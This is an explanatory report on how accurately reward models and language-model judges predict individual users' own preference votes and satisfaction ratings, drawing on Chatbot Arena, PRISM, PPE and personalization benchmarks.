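# How well reward models trained on annotator labels predict individual users' own choices

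## What does a reward model predict, and whose choices is it trained on?

A reward model takes a request and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers train it on human preference labels, which are records of which response somebody preferred. They then use it in place of people, because a chat assistant such as ChatGPT produces far more text in training than anyone could read. The reward model scores the assistant's responses, and the training procedure shifts the assistant towards the kind that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers can also use the scores to choose which of several drafts a user sees.

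The people who supply the labels are seldom the people who use the assistant. Many labels come from annotators, who are paid to compare responses, usually by following a written guideline and usually in conversations they did not start. Other labels are votes pooled from thousands of people. Each user has their own purpose and tastes, so a reward model trained on other people's labels may or may not predict what that user would choose.

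### How labels become scores

Training starts from pairs. Somebody sees one request with two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. The reward model gives the responses the scores r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference into a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

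If response A scores 2.5 and response B scores 1.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same request.

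Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. With a difference of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training lowers the total penalty over all the labels.

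Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 of them prefer A. The total penalty is lowest when the formula gives 73%, so the difference between the two scores settles near 1. The same would happen if one person compared the pair 100 times and picked A 73 times, so the scores can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's choices. As Dong and colleagues describe, developers commonly reduce several people's labels to one by majority vote before fitting the model, which in this example would remove the 27 dissenting labels from the data. The result is a non-personalized reward model, which gives a response the same score whoever the user is.

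A language-model judge does a similar job without being fitted to annotators' labels. It is a general language model given a prompt that contains the request, the responses and an instruction to compare or rate them. In the simplest version tested in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees the request and two responses, reasons step by step and picks one. Its standard for a good response comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt.

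To test either kind of model, researchers keep some recorded choices out of training and check whether the model predicts these held-out choices. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the response the person chose above the other one, and guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a score gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3, and it doesn't account for ties. Per-user accuracy is the same share computed separately for each person. It can differ considerably from pooled accuracy, in which someone with 200 recorded choices counts forty times as much as someone with five.

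### What an annotator cannot see

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain compound interest, and there are two responses, a two-line definition and a page with a worked table. An annotator reads both, consults the guideline and picks one. The person who asked may be an accountant who had forgotten the formula or a sixteen-year-old with an exam in the morning, and these two would probably choose differently. The annotator sees the same short request in either case, and doesn't see what happens later, when the student tries an exercise and gets stuck.

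The text of a conversation does contain some clues to what the user wanted. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked three outsiders to read seven emotional conversations between people and chatbots and tick, from a list, what each user had wanted, such as to vent or to get advice. Their choices overlapped with the users' own by only 7% to 19%. But the best language model reached 71% on the full set of 200 conversations, so the clues were often there. The outsiders may have missed them or ticked too few boxes.

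The most direct evidence comes from studies in which participants and outsiders rate the same dialogues. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers talk to GPT-4o or the open model Llama 3.1 for about ten turns per dialogue. Workers described an emotional experience in half of the dialogues and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the other half. They then rated each dialogue from 1 to 5. For 96 of the 314 dialogues, three outsiders read the transcript and were told to answer the same rating questions as if they were the user.

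The rank correlation between participants' ratings of how much the user liked the dialogue and the outsiders' average ratings was 0.35 for the factual dialogues and 0.14 for the emotional ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The 0.14 correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 50. In one conversation, a worker was excited about moving out west, and the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67 while the worker gave it 1.

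The mean ratings for the emotional dialogues were nevertheless almost identical, 3.47 from participants and 3.50 from outsiders. The outsiders could judge fairly well how much people liked these dialogues in general, but could hardly tell which ones a given person had liked. They also agreed poorly with one another, so the low correlation partly reflects noise in their ratings, not only missing context.

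*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), an earlier and larger comparison, found a similar result. It collected outsiders' ratings of 1,920 dialogues with four older chatbots, and these had a correlation of 0.32 with the participants' own ratings. Averaging the ratings for each chatbot raised the correlation to 0.97, although that figure is based on only four data points. Annotators can therefore be good at judging which system people like better and still predict poorly what one person wanted in one conversation.

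Outsiders can miss problems that matter to the user. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) examines 33 search dialogues on which the user's and trained outsiders' ratings differed by at least two points out of a possible four. Humans played the assistant in these dialogues, but the users asked their own questions. When the user gave the lower rating and explained why, the most common complaint was that an answer was too short to be useful, followed by an answer being too long to search through. Other users complained about an aggressive tone, outdated information or a long wait for a reply, and someone who reads the transcript afterwards doesn't experience that wait. Disagreements this large were far from universal, however. When two dialogues from the same user were compared, the outsiders' first ratings matched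 the user's on which one was better 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the outsiders' ratings.

Asking annotators to rate separate qualities does not necessarily help. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect in outsiders' ratings of chatbots that recommend products or films, meaning that their scores for separate qualities reflected one overall impression.

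### Chatbot Arena

Most tests against users' own choices use two datasets. The larger comes from Chatbot Arena, a free public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor may continue chatting before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models answered only after the vote. It then ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each response.

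These are real choices by people about their own requests, with no guideline, but they differ from ordinary use. Most people who use an assistant get one answer and need it for something, while an Arena visitor compares two and can leave without consequence. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that software and AI account for about 30% of the prompts, which fits that expectation, and that over 1,000 prompts contain only a greeting.

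Having so few votes per user is a bigger problem for questions about individuals. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) that a "user" here is a network address. Two colleagues sharing an office connection can therefore look like one voter with odd tastes.

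To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, with a search engine and three to five minutes for each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the lower agreement with voters to voters overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, but the voters also knew why they had asked their questions, and agreement rates cannot show which side was mistaken about what the voter needed.

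GPT-4, used as a judge on the same battles, agreed with the voters 76% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge, and each of these battles set GPT-4-Turbo against a weaker model. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters was 81% against one opponent and 76% against the other. Ties aside, a rule that always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the voters about as often as GPT-4 did, without reading the responses.

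An old comparison is safer test data than an old rating of good or bad. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, even among returning voters. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People's standards had risen while their preferences between two given models stayed the same.

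### PRISM

The other collection, PRISM, holds much more about each person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey on their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote an opening message and received up to four responses from different models, which they rated by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn.

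The participants were paid like annotators, at £9 an hour, but they started the conversations and had no guideline on what a good response is, so their ratings count here as users' own choices. The setting differed from everyday use. Each person was asked to hold six conversations, of which two had to touch on their values and two on something controversial in their community, while the other two were free. The researchers deliberately sought topics on which people disagree, so abortion and religion come up more often in PRISM than in everyday chatbot use. They also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which removes length as a factor, although it was one of the main things that Chu's searchers complained about. All participants spoke English. Researchers still build on PRISM, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised training.

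Four rated responses to one message yield six pairwise comparisons. Ryan and colleagues converted PRISM's ratings into pairs this way, dropped pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart, and combined the rest with Arena votes in a benchmark for personalized reward models, which also use information about the user to score responses. They kept only users with at least five pairs, requests that a language model classified as open to personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This cut Arena from 13,383 users to 131 and left 723 in PRISM. The typical remaining Arena user had seven pairs, so a single choice changes that user's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Because the filters removed the easy pairs, accuracy will be lower on this benchmark than on everyday requests.

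### Why a prediction can fail

When a reward model prefers the response that the user rejected, the cause may lie in any of four places.

- **A different labeler.** The labels came from somebody else, who had other tastes or a guideline to follow.
- **Missing context.** Neither the labeler nor the model knew that the question about compound interest came from a student with an exam in the morning.
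- **Many people in one score.** The model learned what most labelers preferred, and a user in the minority gets the majority's answer.
- **Inconsistency.** The user might choose differently if asked again, which sets a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach.

In the pilot by Lubrano and colleagues, one of the three outsiders had been the original participant in one of the seven conversations. When asked weeks later to predict their own pairwise choices, this person got 60% of them right.

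Training on users' votes instead of annotators' labels removes the influence of annotation guidelines and outsiders' judgments, but the model still gives each response one score for all users. Giving the model information about the user could supply some of the context and let it score responses differently for people with different tastes, if that information is relevant to the choice. Neither change can raise accuracy above the noise ceiling.

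## How often do general reward models predict the votes people cast on their own conversations?

Most general, non-personalized reward models tested on Arena votes predict 57% to 67% of the votes correctly, meaning they give the higher score to the response the voter chose. A few newer ones reach 70% to 80%. Many of the same models score above 90% on curated benchmarks, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model predicts votes.

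### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) turned Arena votes into a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They sampled 50,000 battles between 20 popular models so that each model appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. They calculated pairwise accuracy on these votes, excluding ties. A second part of PPE uses tasks with verifiable answers instead of votes.

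PPE has fewer than three votes per person, which is too few to measure accuracy for each user. Frick and colleagues wanted many voters so that no single person's taste would dominate. The test measures how often a model agrees with whoever happened to vote, with a sampling error of about one percentage point.

Thirteen reward models matched between 56.6% and 66.6% of the votes. The best was Athene-RM-70B, whose developers include several of the researchers behind PPE. Some language-model judges did slightly better, with GPT-4o at 67.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.3%, and a panel of judges at 68.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% with one published prompt and 62.8% with another.

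Developers trained these reward models on quite different labels, and neither the labels nor model size explains the scores in any simple way. Nvidia trained the largest, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, on paid annotators' ratings, and it scored 59.3%. ArmoRM scored 60.6%. Its training data combine several public datasets into 569,000 examples with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence (Wang, He and colleagues, *Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). Skywork AI trained two models on the same 80,000 public preference pairs, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 56.6%.

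A rule that picks the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, beating five of the 13 reward models. Giving weight to length isn't necessarily a mistake, since longer answers often contain more of what people want, but any predictor that does so will lose accuracy on votes selected because the shorter response won. On those votes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 52.7%, and one reward model, Starling-RM-34B, fell to 39.2%, well below guessing. The size of these drops matters to someone who regularly prefers short answers. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward came first on those votes with 62.7%, despite its poor overall result.

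Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model came last at predicting individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 AI models had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.93 for Athene-RM-70B. Each AI model appears in about 1,600 battles, so errors on single votes largely cancel out, much as outsiders' errors did in Svikhnushina and Pu's comparison of four chatbots.

### Newer results

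In the most recent broad comparison, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, most reward models score between 57% and 65% on PPE's votes, much like in the 2024 comparison. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the language model. They froze the language model inside an existing reward model, FsfairX, and trained two new scoring components on top of it, one on ArmoRM's data and the other on 273,000 preference pairs from a different public collection. The new versions matched 62.5% and 63.0% of the votes, compared with 63.1% for the original. Using different labels barely changed the result, although freezing the language model limited how much the result could change.

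The highest scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its best standard model, with 8 billion parameters, matched 77.3% of PPE's votes, and an experimental version matched 79.8%. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the standard model on the 26 million that passed its checks. Annotators verified a small part of the data. Language models then labeled more pairs, using the annotators' decisions as examples, and reward models helped select which of the remaining pairs to keep.

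For each pair of responses, these annotators also had a language model's notes on the type of task and the qualities a user would probably want, along with a guideline for judging, and they could use search engines and AI assistants. In a smaller experiment, adding labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the language model's notes and guideline, and 3.2 points with the full procedure. Most of those benchmarks test qualities such as correctness and safety, so the gain may not carry over to predicting users' votes.

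The labels can't fully explain the 77.3%, because the team trained another model of the same size on the same 26 million pairs, and it scored 70.6%. Overlap with the test data may also have contributed. PPE's votes are public, and Frick and colleagues warned that they could leak into training data. Arena has also published other sets of votes, including one of roughly 140,000. A model trained on such votes would learn what Arena voters tend to like. That is real information about users, but according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the votes come from people who chose to use Arena and to vote, so they may not represent users elsewhere.

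*DualEval* (2026) compares a public reward model with a proprietary one on 891 Arena votes that had a clear winner. The public model's accuracy ranged from 57% on coding to 71% on mathematics, while the proprietary model's ranged from 72% on miscellaneous requests to 88% on mathematics. Over all 891 votes, these results work out to about 62% for the public model and 75% for the proprietary one. The 88% comes from only 120 votes and could easily be off by six points. Still, the proprietary model did better in all four categories, so public models' scores understate what a non-personalized model can achieve.

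A reward model can predict votes well across all languages combined but very poorly in one of them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched 62.4% of PPE's votes overall but only 43.3% of the Chinese ones. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2025 matched 79.6% of the same Chinese votes.

The language-model judges in Wang and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024. Judges built on the leading models of late 2026 may well predict votes better, though noise in the votes limits how accurate any judge can be.

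### Why scores on RewardBench are so much higher

Developers often test reward models on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 requests covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each request comes with a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen one higher (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports RewardBench scores and accuracy on PPE's votes for ten reward models. The model with the highest RewardBench score, 95.1%, matched 64.2% of the votes. The table below combines some of *WildReward*'s figures with those of Liu and colleagues.

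| Model | Training labels | RewardBench | PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million curated public pairs | 96.4% | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 80,000 curated public pairs | 94.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Annotators' ratings and comparisons | 93.9% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million curated public pairs | 93.7% | 70.6% |
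| ArmoRM | 569,000 public examples with ratings of separate qualities | 90.4% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | No reward-model training | 86.7% | 67.7% |
| WildReward-8B | Feedback in users' follow-up messages | 86.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | No reward-model training | 84.2% | 67.3% |

Much of the difference comes from how hard the pairs are. RewardBench includes pairs of correct and buggy code, and requests that a model either should or shouldn't refuse. Its creators checked the labels by hand, so there is usually a right answer. PPE contains single votes on responses from 20 strong models, nearly all already trained on human feedback. Frick and colleagues chose such models because they expected their responses to be harder for reward models to judge.

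The Arena ratings show how close these contests can be. If two AI models have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected share of wins for model A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time, and one rated 50 points above is expected to win 57% of the time. Always picking the higher-rated model would therefore match only that share of the votes. To do better, a reward model has to detect differences between the particular responses, and some of what decided the vote may not be in the text.

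Difficulty isn't the only reason, however, because models don't rank in roughly the same order on both tests. GPT-4o scores almost eight points lower than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 on RewardBench but four points higher on the votes. WildReward-8B does about as well on the votes as a Skywork model that beats it by seven points on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes didn't change. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Some of the progress on RewardBench probably comes from developers refining one approach that suits that benchmark.

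To find out which kind of score matters in practice, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of the same small assistant, each with a different reward model. They then collected 12,190 votes on Arena in head-to-head comparisons among these copies and a few untouched models. Accuracy on PPE's votes best predicted how highly visitors rated the resulting assistants, with a correlation of up to 0.80, depending on how the researchers combined scores for different kinds of request. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Nine reward models are too few to conclude that a high RewardBench score does harm, but the experiment gives no support for choosing a reward model by that score.

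Judges can also weigh qualities differently from users, and changing how hard the pairs are to judge would not remove that difference. *DSArena* (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people on reports that AI agents wrote for data-analysis tasks, and compared three language-model judges with the voters on 500 of the comparisons. The voters more often chose reports with richer visuals, while the judges gave more credit for heavy tool use, formal validation and statistical support. Voters may have overlooked weak statistics, as Arena voters sometimes overlook factual errors, or they may have needed a report they could read. In either case, a judge that applies a stricter technical standard will mispredict some of their votes.

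### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Arena votes and PRISM ratings, using three filters that removed most of the original pairs. Unlike PPE, the benchmark keeps each person's choices together. They tested non-personalized models on it as well as personalized ones.

1. **Enough choices per user.** The minimum of five pairs cut Arena from 33,000 pairs to 10,092 and PRISM from 68,371 to 52,580.
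2. **Room for taste.** GPT-4o-mini looked for requests and responses on which two reasonable people could disagree. It dropped, for example, a request to sort seven numbers. On examples that the researchers had labeled by hand it was right 83% of the time, so some suitable pairs will have gone too. This left 3,927 pairs in Arena and 26,663 in PRISM.
3. **Disagreement among judges.** The five language-model judges saw each pair twice, with the responses in both orders. Ryan and colleagues removed pairs on which all five agreed, on the grounds that the choice was either obvious or the user had picked a nonsensical answer. This left 1,338 pairs in Arena and 16,705 in PRISM.

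They then set aside half of the users for testing and scored each model on the last 30% of those users' conversations. The table shows non-personalized results, with 95% confidence intervals where Ryan and colleagues give them.

| Model | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B as a judge | 54.2% ± 4.1 | 51.7% ± 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
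| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned reward model | 69.0% ± 5.3 | 61.7% ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned reward model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned reward model | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |

The third filter lowers these scores a great deal. On Arena it removed two thirds of the remaining pairs, mostly ones that a judge would have got right. For example, a judge that is right on 80% of the pairs on which all five models agree and on 55% of the others would score about 71% before the filter and 55% after it. GPT-4o-mini scored 63% to 66% on PPE's unfiltered votes and 60% on the filtered Arena votes. The filter may not account for the whole drop, because the votes and prompts also differed between the two tests.

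The filter also disadvantages some models more than others. It removed every pair that all five judges got right, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were two of those judges. The fine-tuned reward models were not used in the filtering and lost fewer of the pairs they would easily have gotten right. Part of the gap between the Llama judges (54% to 57%) and the fine-tuned models (68% to 71%) therefore comes from how Ryan and colleagues selected the pairs.

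The fine-tuned models also had more relevant training data. Ryan and colleagues trained them on the unfiltered choices outside the test set, 23,025 pairs for Arena and 43,532 for PRISM. These include earlier choices by the test users, but the models weren't shown who made each choice. A model trained this way can learn what visitors to one site or participants in one study tend to like. It can also learn which AI models' styles usually win, because many of the same AI models appear in training and testing.

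Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the fine-tuned models on Arena but much worse than them on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned its newest models on Arena's public votes. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash fits this explanation, since it scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena but no lower on PRISM. But a more capable judge may also have a bigger advantage on Arena, where more requests are technical, than on PRISM's conversations about values and controversial topics.

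The confidence intervals on Arena are wide. The fine-tuned models' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 284 pairs, where three votes move the score by about one point. The intervals of the three fine-tuned models overlap almost entirely, and the result for the 8-billion-parameter judge is compatible with guessing. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals are about as wide as they would be if all 284 votes were independent, although several come from the same person. The intervals on PRISM look much narrower, but pairs that come from the same message are closely related. The fine-tuned models' lead of more than four points over every non-personalized judge on PRISM is large enough to be credible even so, but differences of one or two points between models are not.

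### Reward models that overrate particular AI models

Some of the errors reward models make in predicting users' votes depend on which AI model wrote the response. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score many AI models' responses to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a public test set, and compared each AI model's average score with its Arena rating. The two generally rose together, but a few AI models scored much higher than their ratings justified. The clearest case was gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, which sometimes outscored AI models that Arena voters rated far higher.

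To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues calculate two win rates for a pair of AI models. The first, P, is the rate that follows from their Arena ratings by the formula above. The second, Q, comes from the reward model, which scores both models' responses to every question, and is the average of the resulting Bradley-Terry probabilities. The mismatch degree is then:

mismatch degree = |Q − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

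If Arena ratings imply that a model should win 40% of the time and the reward model gives it 80%, the mismatch degree is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. For gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch degree was 0.64 with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, between 0.51 and 0.55 with three others, and 0.16 with a fifth. *AdaJudge* reports that one of the three, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, was trained on a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs, so the problem isn't limited to reward models trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs.

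Formatting accounts for some of it. When the Skywork model chose between responses from these two AI models, the responses it picked contained 357 emojis and the ones it rejected contained 150. It also tended to pick responses with bold text. Zhu and colleagues think the reward models also respond to many subtler habits of style, which would be hard to list and remove one by one.

They therefore correct the total instead. They subtract a fixed amount from all the overrated AI model's scores until the win rate the reward model gives it matches its win rate on Arena. They then relabel about 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model further on them. This improved Skywork's model by 5.2 points on the chat part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge responses correctly despite differences in style. Further training on the same pairs without the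 adjustment improved it by only 0.2 points. The reward model that started with a mismatch degree of 0.16 hardly changed.

Arena ratings are an imperfect reference here because they summarize votes on visitors' own requests, while the reward models scored answers to AlpacaEval's questions, and an AI model could do relatively better on one set of questions than the other. The mismatch also varied by type of request, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions, so one fixed adjustment is too small for some requests and too large for others. Adjusting each type separately raised Skywork's average on RM-Bench by a further 0.9 points.

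Zhu and colleagues tested the corrected models on benchmarks and on Arena's overall ratings, but not on individual votes. The adjustment gives no information about which users like which style. In the relabeled pairs, the rejected responses contained 313 emojis and the chosen ones 193, so training that corrects an average preference for emojis could make predictions worse for a user who likes them.

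## How well do language-model judges predict how satisfied users say they are?

Language-model judges given only the conversation weakly predict users' satisfaction ratings. In tests on planning conversations and coding sessions, their scores correlated with the users' own ratings at about 0.13 to 0.23. A judge also given a summary of each user's earlier ratings reached 0.36, but some of that gain probably comes from information about how generously each user rates rather than which responses they like.

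### Why a rating is harder to predict than a vote

GPT-4o matched about two thirds of Arena votes. A voter who is hard to please thinks less of both responses equally, so their choice between them stays the same, but they would give a single response a lower rating. For example, two people might like the same travel plan equally, but one gives it a 5 and the other gives it a 4 because they never give a 5. A judge that predicts 5 for both is wrong about the second rating even though it was right about how much that person liked the plan.

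People seem to carry such habits from one task to another. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer "neutral". Ten annotators did both tasks, and how often they chose neutral in one correlated at 0.73 with how often they chose it in the other. Annotators who often chose neutral were also harder for a language model to predict, most clearly on helpfulness. Ten people is a small sample, and they were not rating their own conversations.

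The other difficulty is that most ratings are favorable. In the conversations that Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, users gave 84% of responses a 4 or 5 out of 5. A program that always predicted "satisfied" would be right 84% of the time and would never find a problem. Researchers therefore prefer measures that such a program can't do well on, such as correlation. For finding the responses that users rated 3 or lower, the usual measure is F1:

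F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged responses that the user rated low, and recall is the share of low-rated responses that the judge flagged. With 16% of ratings at 3 or below, flagging every response gives a precision of 0.16, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.27. A judge needs a higher F1 than that to be of much use.

### Ratings of responses in planning conversations

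The conversations come from 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students, who talked to AI assistants to plan recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. Each participant got a short task description and instructions to follow their own needs and add their own requirements. After the conversation, they rated every response from 1 to 5. A 4 meant they were satisfied but saw room for improvement, and a 5 meant that no better response was obvious. As in PRISM, paid participants rated answers to their own messages.

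The main test covers 6,474 responses and 90 users. All the judges ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Method | Uses the user's past ratings | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model trained on ratings (two versions) | No | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Generic judges (five versions) | No | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Judge shown similar past responses and their ratings | Yes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
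| Copying the rating of the most similar past response | Yes | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a memory of the user | Yes | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The best generic judge's correlation of 0.21 means that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ratings, and a correlation of 0.36 means about 13%. Four of the five generic judges were no better at finding low-rated responses than flagging every response would be. The five differed in their scoring instructions and in whether the prompt contained examples, so the weak results don't depend on one badly worded prompt, though they may depend on the small model.

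The copying method finds the most similar response in the same user's conversations on other kinds of task and repeats its rating, without assessing the new response. It correlated better with users' ratings than every generic judge did, which suggests that who is rating matters a great deal. Oddly, a judge that received such past examples and their ratings in its prompt did much worse than copying and almost never identified a low rating correctly.

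These correlations pool all the users, so a method can score well by predicting only how high each user tends to rate. Suppose one user gives mostly 5s and another mostly 3s. Always predicting 5 for the first and 3 for the second would correlate highly with their combined ratings, without distinguishing the responses either user preferred. Wang and colleagues define a measure that avoids this by first subtracting each user's average, but their tables give no results for it. The tables also omit the simplest comparison, predicting each user's past average every time. The difference between 0.21 and 0.36 therefore doesn't show how much knowing a user's tastes helps. But the memory judge beat copying by a wide margin on F1, which suggests that its predictions also reflect something about the responses.

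### How the memory judge works

To predict someone's ratings of travel advice, the system builds a memory from that person's profile and their rated conversations about recipes, gifts and learning, without using any of their travel ratings. A language model groups the old responses by rating and compares neighboring groups to identify what raised a response from 3 to 4 for this user, and from 4 to 5. It records these differences along with the user's average rating, the share of their ratings at each score, their particular requirements and the format they like. The instructions forbid descriptions that would fit anybody.

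The judge then reads the memory, the profile, the task, the last few messages and the new response. It first checks whether the response meets this user's standard for a 4. If so, it checks the standard for a 5. Otherwise, it picks 1, 2 or 3 depending on how serious the faults are.

The last step is calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores to the user's habits. Wang and colleagues tried two methods. The simpler one shifts all the scores by the same amount:

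adjusted score = judge's score + (user's past average − judge's average for this user and task)

The first method shifts the judge's scores so that their average matches the user's past average, then rounds them and keeps them between 1 and 5. If the user's past ratings average 3.6 and the judge's new scores average 4.6, every score drops by one before rounding. The second method, which produced the 0.36, ranks the responses by the judge's scores and assigns ratings in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. For someone who gave 5 to 60% of responses, 4 to 30% and 3 to 10%, the top 60% get a 5, the next 30% get a 4 and the rest get a 3. Both methods need the judge's scores for a whole batch of responses, about 18 on average in this test, so as described, neither could adjust the score of a single response when a user receives it.

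A smaller experiment with 20 users and 1,594 responses separates some of these parts.

| Judge | Correlation | F1 for low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no memory | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory and shifted average | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory and matched proportions | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, memory and matched proportions | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, memory and matched proportions | 0.42 | 0.42 |

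Memory made by far the largest difference, and calibration added a little more. But the memory contains the user's average rating and how often they gave each rating, as well as a written description of their standards. No version gave the judge only the numbers, and none calibrated a judge that had no memory. So the experiment can't show whether the description of the user's standards helped or whether the improvement came mostly from information about how generously the user rates.

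Stronger models did better with the same kind of memory. Wang and colleagues didn't test them without memory, so a stronger generic judge might close part of the gap. Calibration also helped the stronger models less at finding low ratings, raising GPT-5.4-mini's F1 only from 0.40 to 0.42 and slightly lowering Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's.

Memory can also mislead the judge. One user asked for help with an anniversary gift and gave the response a 2 because it didn't meet the request. The judge gave it a 3, and its explanation cited unmet travel and language-learning requirements from the user's other conversations.

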